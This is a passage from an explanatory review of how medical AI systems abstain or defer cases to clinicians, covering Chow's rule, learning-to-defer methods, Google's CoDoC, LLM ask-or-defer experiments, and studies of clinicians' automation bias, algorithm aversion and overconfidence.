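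Many systems hand over the cases with the highest entropy, which peaks at a disease probability of 50%. This rule is right only if misses and false alarms are equally harmful. If a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, clearing and recalling a patient have the same expected harm at a probability of 1/21, or 4.8%. The expected harm of an automatic decision is highest at that point.

Chow's rule also requires correct probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

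### The error rate and the share of cases answered

A hospital that cannot quantify the harm of errors can still plot how abstention changes the error rate. The analyst sorts the test cases by the model's confidence, from highest to lowest. For each confidence cut-off, the horizontal axis shows the share of cases the model answers, and the vertical axis shows the error rate among them. If the confidence is informative, the error rate falls as the model answers fewer cases. A flat line means that withholding the least confident cases is no better than withholding cases at random.

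For example, a model that is wrong on 2% of 800 confident cases and 30% of 200 uncertain ones makes 16 + 60 = 76 errors, an error rate of 7.6%. If the uncertain cases go to a clinician, the model's error rate on the other 800 is 2%. Sending 200 randomly chosen cases instead would leave the rate at about 7.6%.

The error curve depends only on the order of the cases, so temperature scaling does not change it when there are two possible answers. This helps explain the results of Hossain and colleagues, who added an abstention step to their medical question-answering method. When they moved models from one examination to another, the uncorrected version gave confident wrong answers to about 21% of the high-severity questions. Their method reduced this to nearly zero, but the area under the error curve did not improve. So at a given share of questions answered, the models were on average wrong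 about as often as before. The method made them less confident and withheld more answers, which is safer but leaves more work for people.

A much steeper curve comes from children's epilepsy clinics in Uganda, where specialists are scarce. In *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care*, Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had a language model predict which drugs the treating physician would prescribe. Over 15 rounds, the system compared its suggestions with the prescriptions given to 50 patients and added the lessons to its own instructions. It then kept five versions of the instructions as an ensemble. With each version, the model ranks three drug regimens, which get 0.85, 0.11 and 0.04 points in that order. A regimen's confidence is its average points across the versions, with more weight on those that did well on validation patients. If the weights are equal,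 a regimen ranked first by three versions and second by two has a confidence of 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.11 = 0.55.

The system's first choice matched the physician's prescription at 70% of visits in one group of patients and 75% in another. The match rate rose to 95% in the half of cases where the system was most confident and 99% in the most confident quarter. These figures imply a match rate of only about 45% to 55% in the less confident half, so handing those cases to specialists would focus their attention where the system and physicians disagreed most often. But a match with the prescription does not show that the drug controlled the seizures. The model's inputs also included each child's earlier prescriptions, and many of the confident cases may have been children who stayed on the same drug.

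### Learning to defer

The error curve doesn't show what happens to the cases the model withholds. In the example with 76 errors, suppose a clinician takes over the 200 uncertain cases. If the clinician is wrong on 15% of them, the total falls to 16 + 30 = 46 errors. If the clinician is wrong on 35%, it rises to 16 + 70 = 86, which is worse than letting the model answer everything. The handover helps only if the clinician's error rate on those cases is below the model's 30%. A clinician's average error rate is a poor guide to this rate, because images that are ambiguous to the model may also be ambiguous to clinicians.

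Handing over only some of the uncertain cases can reduce errors even when the clinician and the model have the same average error rate on them. Suppose the model errs on 30% of cases in each half of the 200 uncertain cases, while the clinician errs on 10% of the first half and 50% of the second. Handing over all 200 leaves 76 errors in total, the same as handing over none. Handing over only the first half leaves 56, of which the clinician makes 10, the model makes 30 on the second half, and 16 are on cases outside the 200.

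Learning to defer trains software to find that first half. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018), in *Predict Responsibly*, trained a model to minimise the errors of the whole team, including those of an outside decision-maker. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, treat "defer" as one more answer on the model's list. For every training case they need the true diagnosis and the clinician's own answer. The network gives each diagnosis, and the option to defer, a share q of the total, and training minimises

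loss = −log(q_true) − c × log(q_defer),

where c is 1 if the clinician was right about that case and 0 if not. Over many similar cases, the loss is lowest when each diagnosis gets a share proportional to its probability and "defer" gets a share proportional to the clinician's chance of being right.

For example, suppose the model gives disease a probability of 0.70 and no disease 0.30. If clinicians are right about such cases 85% of the time, the shares for disease, no disease and deferral are 0.38, 0.16 and 0.46, so the software defers. If clinicians are right only 60% of the time, the model's own uncertainty is the same, but the shares become 0.44, 0.19 and 0.38, so the software answers "disease".

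Improving performance through deferral can require handing many cases to a clinician. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* tested learning to defer on the task of using medical records to recognise patients who had other serious illnesses. When the network answered every case, its F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive answers that are right, was 0.70. To reach 0.82, ordinary learning to defer had to hand over 54% of patients, while a version that also used the model's uncertainty handed over 49%. Deferring by uncertainty alone brought only a minor benefit.

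A hospital also needs records of what its clinicians decided without the software. Some of those clinicians may have since left or improved, so a rule fitted to their decisions can go out of date even if the diagnostic model does not.

### CoDoC

CoDoC, developed at Google and published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, applies this idea to diagnostic software that a hospital cannot alter. The preprint *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes it. In use, CoDoC's only input is the diagnostic model's score. To fit its rule for deferring cases to clinicians, the developers need the score, the confirmed diagnosis and the clinicians' decision for each past case.

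When the model would recall a woman, deferring to clinicians changes the result only if they would clear her, which is a gain if she is healthy and a loss if she has cancer. Suppose that, within some range of scores, clinicians would clear 25 healthy women for every 10,000 healthy women screened, and one woman with cancer for every 100 with cancer. Deferring in that range then raises specificity by 0.25 percentage points and lowers sensitivity by 1 point, so it is worthwhile only if the hospital gives specificity more than four times the weight of sensitivity. Such a weighting can be reasonable because, at a prevalence of 0.8%, deferring avoids about 31 false alarms for each additional missed cancer.

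CoDoC makes this comparison at every score. Its developers fitted the rule on 12,169 British examinations, of which only 243 showed cancer. With so few cancers, many different cut-offs can look equally good, so the developers smoothed the score distributions before comparing them. They used another 48,586 examinations to choose the amount of smoothing.

They then simulated the system on examinations of 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months.

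| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Double reading without AI | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC with one reader, set for sensitivity | 72.6% | 91.8% |
| CoDoC with one reader, set for specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% |

The fourth row is the most impressive. Compared with double reading, about 200 fewer healthy women would have been recalled, with no loss of sensitivity, and the readers' workload would have fallen by about two-thirds. (The study's summary gives a 25% reduction in false positives, but the specificities in the table imply about 21%.)

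The last row needs more caution because the arrangement's sensitivity was 3.2 percentage points lower than that of double reading, which means it missed about 13 more of the 414 cancers. Dvijotham and colleagues describe it as more accurate than double reading, with 15% of one reader's workload. Their tests counted a result as "non-inferior" if it was worse by less than five percentage points, which is a wide margin for missed cancers.

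The team also tried CoDoC with a different mammography model at a New York hospital. CoDoC's sensitivity was 96.7%, compared with 86.7% for the model alone, but the test set contained only about 30 cancers, so the difference is about three more cancers detected. For tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5–15% with three of five commercial products. With the other two, no rule based on the product's score could have improved results significantly. A score helps to choose between model and clinician only if it separates the cases the model handles better from those the clinician handles better.

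No clinician worked with CoDoC in these tests. When the rule deferred a case, the simulation used the decision readers had made years earlier, so Google DeepMind (2023) called the medical setting hypothetical.

Later work has extended the approach to other diseases. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist for liver fibrosis staging* cites CoDoC and combines a model that is better at recognising early scarring of the liver with radiologists, who are better at recognising cirrhosis. The combined system reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92%. This supports the general idea of dividing cases by who reads them better, but a different system's results do not confirm CoDoC's results in breast screening.

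### Asking for a missing test or fact

Sometimes neither the model nor a clinician should decide yet, because a low-burden test would settle the question. Chow's rule extends easily to include this option. The expected loss from testing is the loss from the test itself plus the average loss from the best action once the result is known.

Suppose a patient has a 30% chance of a disease, and we assign a loss of 1 to either kind of error, 0.20 to a handover and 0.02 to a blood test. Answering "no disease" now has an expected loss of 0.30. The test is right for 90% of people with the disease and 90% of those without it. About 66% of such patients will test negative, which lowers their risk to 4.5%, so the software can clear them with an expected loss of 0.045. The other 34% will test positive, which raises their risk to 79%, and handing them over then has a slightly lower expected loss than diagnosing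 them automatically (0.20 against 0.21). Testing first has an expected loss of 0.02 + 0.66 × 0.045 + 0.34 × 0.20, or about 0.12, so it is better than answering or handing over immediately.

Current language models do not make this calculation reliably. Yang and Wu (2026) tested three of them in *Decide, Ask, or Defer* on 50 synthetic patients covering 49 diseases. They showed each model 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of each patient's findings, which made 200 situations. The model could diagnose, ask or defer, and the prompt did not reveal how much information was missing. If the model chose to ask, it was shown the remaining questions without their answers and picked one. It then received the answer from the patient's record and had to diagnose or defer.

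At least two of the models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations. Qwen 3.8 27B asked for more in 80% of cases when it had a quarter of the findings, which is sensible, but it still asked in 50% of cases when it had all of them and there was nothing left to reveal. Gemini 3.7 Flash did so in 6% of those cases and GPT-5.6 Terra in 2%. (Yang and Wu ran the GPT model with its reasoning switched off but fixed no such setting for the others, so these differences may not be due to the models alone.)

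Yang and Wu also checked whether Qwen chose useful questions by comparing each one with a question drawn at random from the same list. Over 105 pairs, Qwen made 71 diagnoses after its own questions, of which 46 (65%) were correct, and 60 after the random ones, of which 40 (67%) were correct. The differences are small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that Qwen's questions made its diagnoses more accurate.

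The comparison with a simpler choice, in which Qwen could only diagnose or abstain, was no more encouraging.

| Qwen, 200 situations | Diagnose or abstain | Diagnose, ask or defer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnoses | 32 | 30 |
| No diagnosis | 63 | 92 |

With the third option, Qwen made 27 fewer correct diagnoses and only two fewer wrong ones. Wrong diagnoses fell by seven in the 50 situations with complete information, where Qwen often asked for more instead of answering. They must therefore have risen by five in the situations with missing information, where asking was supposed to help.

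The synthetic records do not specify the best action in each situation, so Yang and Wu could not judge whether a particular question or handover was appropriate. They also let the model ask only one question, though a doctor would often ask several and a model might do better with more.

### Rare conditions

A handover rule can look good overall but fail for patients with a rare disease. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction in Multimodal Clinical Condition Classification* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) studied models that detect 25 conditions from intensive-care records and chest X-rays. The main model, MedFuse, had an average AUC of 0.739 when it answered every case. When it abstained on the cases with the highest entropy, its AUC among the remaining patients, averaged over all cut-offs, was only 0.705, although abstention should raise it. The results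 were worst for several uncommon conditions.

They attribute the failure to miscalibration. MedFuse had an expected calibration error of only about 2% across all patients, but 49% among patients who had the condition. The 49% figure is misleading because it covers only patients with the condition. If a condition affects 5% of patients and a model assigns every patient a 5% risk, the model is perfectly calibrated, yet its error among patients with the condition is 95 percentage points. The figure therefore partly reflects how rare the condition is and how hard it is to recognise.

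A falling AUC is also weak evidence that abstention did harm. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have a rare condition. A perfectly calibrated model gives 100 patients a risk of 10% and the other 900 a risk of 1.1%, and each group contains ten patients with the condition. The AUC is 0.70. Entropy is higher in the first group, so the software hands those 100 patients to a clinician. The remaining 900 all have the same score, so the AUC among them drops to 0.50, even though the software correctly handed over the patients whose outcomes were least certain.

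The more serious problem is the ten patients in the large group whom the software classifies as healthy with high confidence, so no clinician checks them. The error rate among the cases it answers falls from 2% before the handover to 1.1%, so the overall error curve looks excellent even though the software misses half of the patients with the disease. With the costs in the last row of the first table, Chow's rule would hand over all 900 as well, because 1.1% is above the limit of 0.6%.

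Miscalibration can prevent that. If the model estimated those 900 patients' risk at 0.3% instead of 1.1%, it would clear them all automatically, and no person would look at their cases. Yet an error of less than one percentage point hardly affects the model's overall calibration.

Lechuga López and colleagues gave rare conditions more weight during training, which raised the average AUC with abstention to 0.764, but the improvement varied between conditions and was rarely statistically significant. A hospital should therefore plot a separate error curve for each important condition and count the patients with that condition among the cases the software keeps.

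### Limited time and repeated use of one signal

Chow's rule does not limit how many cases are handed over. If staff can read only 100 of the 200 uncertain cases in the earlier example, and err on 15% of them, the total is 16 + 15 + 30 = 61 errors, compared with 46 if they read all 200. Staff should read the cases where a human decision helps most, which are not always the most uncertain ones.

The number of handovers can also change without warning. If a new scanner doubles the number of uncertain cases to 400, a fixed threshold sends all 400 to staff who have time for 200. The hospital could instead hand over a fixed share of cases, but then the software would answer the other 200 uncertain cases itself. Mammography programmes face the same choice when they use score thresholds to decide how many radiologists read an examination.

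One way to save time is a cascade, in which a small model passes difficult cases to a larger one and only the remainder go to a person. *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) describes one built from two versions of Llama, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. After the small model answers, a model estimates the probability that the answer is correct from the probabilities of the tokens "YES" and "NO". A regression fitted to 100 examples then converts this estimate into a calibrated confidence and a standard deviation. Questions with low confidence go to the larger model, and those with a large standard deviation go to a person.

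At each step, both numbers come from the same verification score. The standard deviation mainly reflects how well 100 examples determine the regression at that score, so it adds no information about the patient. A wrong answer with a high score can therefore pass both checks.

The cascade worked well on school science questions. With the larger model doing the checking, the best method gained 118% more accuracy per unit of additional computation on the easier set, and 38% more on the harder one, than a baseline that amounts to sending questions to the larger model at random. On the two sets of medical questions, the same method's results were +6% and −4%, with standard errors of about 9 points, so it did no better than random selection. Tang and Chen cite this work when they say that cascading on the same signal "buys little".

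Fanconi and van der Schaar are more positive overall. In a second experiment, the cascade adjusted its thresholds as it went along, and the total penalty for errors, computation and handovers was lower than with either model alone on three of the four question sets, including one of the medical sets. Both models are small by current standards, and a stronger model might estimate more accurately whether its answers are correct. However, the calculation gave every handover the same penalty, a tenth of that for an error, and assumed that the correct answer would then become available.

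Most evaluations assume that, after a handover, the clinician decides as if no AI existed. The CoDoC simulation used readings made before the system was built, and Olsson and colleagues assumed that an expert would diagnose the flagged prostate biopsies correctly. In practice, the clinician may know that the software declined to answer, and may see mostly difficult cases. An experiment described in the next section tests whether this changes clinicians' decisions. In the worked example, the handover would lose its whole benefit if the clinician's error rate rose from 15% to 30%.

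## How clinicians respond to AI advice, stated uncertainty and abstention

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested whether a deferral in itself changes clinicians' decisions, using 259 hospital clinicians in nine American states. The clinicians chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure, a severe shortness of breath with three common causes. Doctors treat pneumonia with antibiotics, heart failure with diuretics (drugs that remove fluid), and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting narrowing of the airways) with steroids. A patient can have any combination of the three or none, so each case requires three separate decisions, and software can give a prediction for one condition and withhold one for another.

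### An experiment with withheld predictions

Each clinician worked through nine written cases from a pool of 45, all based on real patients. Each case included the patient's history, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's records to establish the true diagnoses.

The clinicians assessed the first three cases without AI. They then learned about a tool that scores each condition from 0 to 100, and used it for the other six cases. Of the clinicians, 125 were randomly assigned to see every score. For the other 134, the tool replaced some scores with a message that the model "defers to you". Before continuing, these clinicians had to confirm that the message did not indicate whether the patient had the condition.

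Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so that they could study clinicians' reactions separately from the quality of any deferral algorithm. From the model's 135 predictions (three for each patient), they picked 28, of which only about 10% were correct. Of the other 107, which everyone saw, 91% were correct. The table covers only decisions about the conditions behind the 28 predictions.

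| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Showing clinicians the bad predictions led them to give more unneeded treatments and miss more needed ones. Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatments back to the level seen without AI but did not reduce missed ones. Out of every 100 treatments that patients needed, clinicians gave 69 without AI, 59 with the bad prediction and 58 when the AI deferred. Jabbour and colleagues say missed treatment may be the more harmful error in respiratory failure, and cite a review of delayed antibiotics in severe infections.

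The share of wrong decisions rose from 38% without AI to 45% after a deferral, a factor of about 1.2. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, where a clinician takes over the 200 uncertain ones, increasing the clinician's errors by the same factor would raise the total from 46 to about 52. The model alone makes 76 errors, so most of the benefit of handing over the uncertain cases would remain.

The fall from 62% to 50% was highly significant, and both increases in missed treatments were significant at the usual 5% level. The fall from 62% to 55% was not significant at that level, and Jabbour and colleagues report no test of 55% against 50%. The three rows come from separate statistical models, so their figures are not exactly consistent. For example, clinicians who omit 42% of needed treatments and give 41% of unneeded ones would be right in 58% to 59% of their decisions, not 55%.

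### Why clinicians missed more treatments

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the deferral message to mean that the patient did not have the condition, even though those clinicians had just confirmed that it didn't mean this. If so, they should also have given fewer unneeded treatments, but that rate hardly changed (41% against 40%). The confidence interval runs from 19% to 68%, so the estimate is too imprecise to rule out such an effect.

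Their other suggestion is availability bias, the tendency to judge things as more likely when they come to mind easily. A clinician who sees scores for pneumonia and heart failure may think less about COPD, whose score is missing. An earlier wildlife conservation experiment by Bondi and colleagues (2022) fits this explanation. Its participants saw either the whole AI answer or none of it, and deferral did reduce the harm from wrong predictions. But the task and the participants were so different that the comparison is only suggestive.

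The order of the cases may also have contributed. Clinicians were randomly assigned to receive deferrals or not, but all of them did the cases without AI first. Both groups missed more treatments in the later cases, which could have happened because they became tired or hurried during the survey of about 20 minutes. Tiredness would not easily explain why unneeded treatments increased in only one group. A third group working without AI throughout would have shown how much of the change came from the order.

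The effects differed between groups of clinicians.

| | Clinicians | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 191 | 62% | 52% | 54% |
| Physician assistants and nurse practitioners | 66 | 66% | 48% | 61% |
| Had used decision support before | 78 | 61% | 52% | 61% |
| Had not | 181 | 64% | 52% | 55% |

(The figures are shares of correct treatment decisions.)

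Among clinicians who had used clinical decision support tools, deferral restored accuracy completely, and missed treatments rose only from 35% to 37%. Among the others, missed treatments rose from 30% to 43%. Practice may not explain this difference. Jabbour and colleagues treat the subgroup results as exploratory and did not test them for significance, and the experienced users were also older, more often male and more often physicians. Their experience may not have been with AI, because the survey asked about "a clinical decision support tool", which could be as simple as an automatic warning about a drug interaction.

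The setting was also artificial, because no patient depended on the answers and half of the cases with AI contained at least one of the 28 bad predictions. The registered main outcome was diagnostic accuracy rather than treatment, though both showed similar trends.

### Automation bias

The middle column of the first table shows automation bias, and other experiments have found much larger effects. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had radiologists rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. These gaps reflect both the harm from wrong suggestions and any help from right ones. In *Augmentation or erosion*, a review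 of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) ranks results from simulated reading experiments like this one below those of the large screening trials and regards them as a reason for further research.

Experience seems to offer some protection against automation bias. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, about 20 residents (doctors in specialist training) judged written breast-imaging cases with simulated AI risk estimates. The odds of automation bias among the more advanced residents were 0.09 times those among the less advanced. If half of the less advanced residents' decisions followed wrong advice, about 8% of the more advanced residents' decisions would. With so few residents, the true difference could be much smaller. Even the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment were wrong more often than right when the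 AI's suggestion was wrong.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate a language model's output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

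Blinded reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning. The average score was 84.9% in the group that received only sound advice and 73.3% in the group whose advice included errors, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. Since only half of the recommendations contained errors, the loss on those cases was probably about twice the average, or 23 to 28 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the loss among those who read the faulty advice may have been even larger.

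Every participant had taken the course, so the trial does not show whether it helped. The physicians with faulty advice did worse than those with sound advice, but no group worked without AI, so they might have done as badly with no advice.

Another hope is that doctors will notice from their patients' outcomes that a tool is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians recruited online. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive, but the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100 for each group. The right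 answer was the recovery rate with treatment minus the rate without it.

| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered with treatment | 70% | 70% |
| Recovered without treatment | 20% | 70% |
| Right answer for both groups | 50 | 0 |
| Treated, "highly sensitive" | 89% | 78% |
| Treated, "less sensitive" | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
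| Rated effectiveness, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |

The labels influenced both how the physicians treated patients and what they believed afterwards. In the second experiment, the physicians also credited a useless drug with a substantial effect. The ratings for the "highly sensitive" group, 69.5 and 67.6, are close to 70%, the recovery rate among treated patients. Many physicians therefore probably judged the drug by how often treated patients recovered and neglected to compare them with untreated patients.

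The physicians' treatment choices made that comparison harder. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to estimate how many would recover without the drug. This explanation does not hold for the "less sensitive" patients in the second experiment, because the average physician left about 19 of them untreated, and about 13 of those recovered.

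Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that trusting the label could be reasonable when a doctor knows nothing else about the disease, but argue that the recovery rates should at least have changed the physicians' ratings of the drug. Because every label was presented as coming from AI, the experiments cannot show whether doctors would have questioned a human colleague's classification more readily. In the team's earlier study, members of the public made the same mistake when the instructions did not present the labels as AI-based. Positive attitudes to AI also made no significant difference to how often physicians gave the drug in the first experiment.

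These results show that it is unsafe to rely on individual doctors to detect a faulty tool. Staff who monitored recall rates in British breast screening did notice the problem, but they had totals for a whole service. A doctor who sees one patient at a time and follows the tool's advice rarely has the comparison group that would expose an error.

The timing of advice also matters. The researcher Xu reports in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that both lay people and physicians deferred more to an AI recommendation if they saw it before forming their own view. Explanations written by a language model had a particularly strong effect on physicians who saw them first. Hospitals could therefore require clinicians to record a diagnosis before seeing the advice, but clinicians would then have to do all the usual work, so the software would save no time.

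### Displays of uncertainty

If clinicians knew which recommendations were doubtful, they could check those and accept the rest. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a display designed for this purpose. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors, the same proportion as in the faulty arm of Qazi and colleagues' trial.

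A control group saw only the recommendations. The other physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. The rating was an average from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw this additional information scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the control group (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

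This result is encouraging, but an average over all six cases does not show whether physicians became more selective about which advice they relied on. They might score 15 points higher on the cases with faulty advice and the same as before on the others. Or they might become more suspicious of all the advice, gaining 25 points on the faulty cases and losing 10 on the sound ones. If half of the advice is wrong, both changes raise the average by 7.5 points. If only one recommendation in ten were wrong, the first change would raise the average by 1.5 points and the second would lower it by 6.5.

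The test may also have favoured the display. The researchers put the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, so there was no particular reason for the other three models to make the same mistakes. In ordinary use, models trained on similar text may share an error, and the display would then show a green light for a wrong diagnosis.

The trial presented the number, the colour and the benchmark figure together, so it is unclear which of them helped. A colour is quick to read but, like a recall threshold, it discards information, since someone has to choose the cutoff between green and amber. The trial did not test ranges or verbal phrases. A range could be useful for patients like the two in Kompa and colleagues' example, whose heart disease risks were similar but whose estimates differed in stability.

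The respiratory failure experiment showed clinicians rescaled model scores rather than probabilities. Jabbour and colleagues chose cut-offs so that the model flagged each condition about as often as it occurred, which was in 31% of patients for pneumonia and 8% for COPD. They then rescaled the scores so that each cut-off appeared as 50. A score of 50 for COPD therefore marked the boundary between "unlikely" and "likely", not a 50% chance of disease. The clinicians' reactions to these scores are weak evidence of how they would use calibrated probabilities.

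### Neglect of correct advice

Clinicians also reject correct advice. *Influence of artificial intelligence on ophthalmologists' judgments in glaucoma* reports an experiment that allows a comparison of this error with accepting wrong advice. In it, 45 ophthalmologists judged the presence and severity of glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, from 120 photographs of the back of the eye. At least a week later, they judged the same photographs again with AI answers, 30% of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong.

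The doctors were right 48.4% of the time without AI and 59.6% with it. They would have scored 70% by copying every AI answer. When the AI answer was right, they gave a wrong answer in 36.1% of cases. When the AI answer was wrong, they were right 47.9% of the time, close to their overall result without AI, so the wrong answers may have done little harm.

In about 25 of every 100 judgements made with AI, the doctor was wrong although the AI was right, and in about 16 both were wrong. More of the errors therefore came from neglecting correct advice than from bad advice. The doctors didn't know how reliable the tool was, however, so their caution is understandable. Part of their improvement may have come from seeing the photographs a second time.

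An article in Medical Economics attributes this behaviour to algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust and override algorithmic advice even after being told it is more accurate. According to the article, about three-quarters of studies on the subject have found this tendency, and it is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. The same person can show both algorithm aversion and automation bias, although the two seem to conflict. For example, a doctor who follows half of all recommendations, regardless of their quality, accepts half of the wrong ones and rejects half of the right ones.

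Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment with professional radiologists, reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. Seeing AI predictions did not always improve the radiologists' performance, but seeing the patient's history did. When they combined the AI prediction with their own reading, the radiologists gave the prediction too little weight and wrongly treated the two as independent evidence.

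The mistakes are easiest to see with likelihood ratios. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, so the starting odds are 1/9. A radiologist sees a shadow that is three times as common in patients with the disease, and the AI gives a score that is nine times as common in them. If these are independent, the combined odds are

1/9 × 3 × 9 = 3,

which is a probability of 75%. A radiologist who gives the AI score too little weight, treating its ratio as 3 instead of 9, arrives at odds of 1, or 50%.

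Now suppose the AI score depends on the same shadow and already includes everything the radiologist can see. The radiologist's reading then adds nothing, so the correct odds are 1/9 × 9 = 1, or a probability of 50%, and 75% is too high. A radiologist who makes both mistakes reaches 50% by accident. When the two readings disagree, the errors may not cancel. A radiologist who considers disease unlikely will give too little weight to a strong AI warning and may clear a sick patient.

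Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to the radiologist or the AI alone than to have a radiologist read it with AI assistance. This conclusion supports the deferral rules in the previous section, although the respiratory failure experiment shows that a deferral may also affect the clinician's decision.

The pattern extends beyond radiology. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Compared with the better of the two, the combination tended to do worse when the AI was better alone and to do better when the people were. This makes sense if people are poor at recognising when the AI is right, because overriding a more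 accurate AI is then more likely to introduce an error than to remove one.

Few of those experiments involved clinicians. But Medical Economics cites a later review of 52 clinical studies from 2025 that similarly found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone. Sánchez describes a trial in which access to GPT-4 barely improved physicians' diagnostic reasoning. Physicians with access scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 92%.

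Neither review shows that clinicians are redundant. The clinician or model that did better in an experiment may have done so only on that experiment's cases, and a model that ranks first in one hospital may do badly after a change of scanner. Comparison with "the better of the two" is also a high standard, because a hospital often does not know in advance which will be better.

### Clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses

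To use advice selectively, a clinician has to judge the reliability of their own opinion as well as the software's. Researchers from the University of Haifa, the Technion and Rambam hospital examined how well clinicians judge their own opinions. Gueta (2026) describes their *Radiology* study in the ynet article *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success*. Twenty-eight radiologists and 50 other medical professionals, including orthopaedic surgeons and paediatricians, judged whether each of 48 bone X-rays showed a tumour or was normal. In the difficult cases they were right about 37% of the time, but their average confidence was about 80%.

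Guessing between two possible answers would be right half the time, so the difficult X-rays must have been misleading rather than just unclear, with harmless features that looked like tumours or tumours that looked harmless. If the researchers defined difficult cases by how many participants got them wrong, that selection would explain some of the gap between confidence and accuracy. Even so, the participants' confidence did little to indicate that these cases were different. Eyal Bercovich, one of the study's leaders, attributes the result to a general human limitation, not a lack of professionalism.

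Other studies also find that confidence is least informative on difficult cases. In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, interns diagnosed 65% of easy cases and 40% of difficult ones correctly, while their average confidence fell only from 6.3 to 5.4. Differences in confidence accounted for 18% of the variation in accuracy on easy cases and 2% on difficult ones. Telling interns how they had performed, or giving them information about the cases, made their confidence more accurate on easy cases but not on difficult ones.

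The gap between confidence and accuracy can be much smaller. Participants in *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology* correctly identified 62.8% of melanoma cases and were 69.2% confident on average, a difference of about six percentage points. Overconfidence appeared at every stage of training and was worst among medical students. In 12.1% of the melanoma cases, the participant missed the diagnosis and recommended doing nothing. About two-thirds of the wrong diagnoses therefore still led to a further step, such as a test or a referral, that could have corrected the mistake.

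The reason doctors fail to recognise their weakest diagnoses is less certain. *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* suggests that judging how reliable a diagnosis is takes the same knowledge as making it. If so, a doctor who has never learned to tell a rare tumour from a harmless growth would have no reason to feel unsure. The study was small, but the idea fits the interns' results and would explain why general warnings about overconfidence have had little success.

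Deferred cases are often difficult, so a hospital should measure clinicians' error rates on them instead of relying on how sure the clinicians feel.

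## Sharing the reading of scans in breast cancer screening

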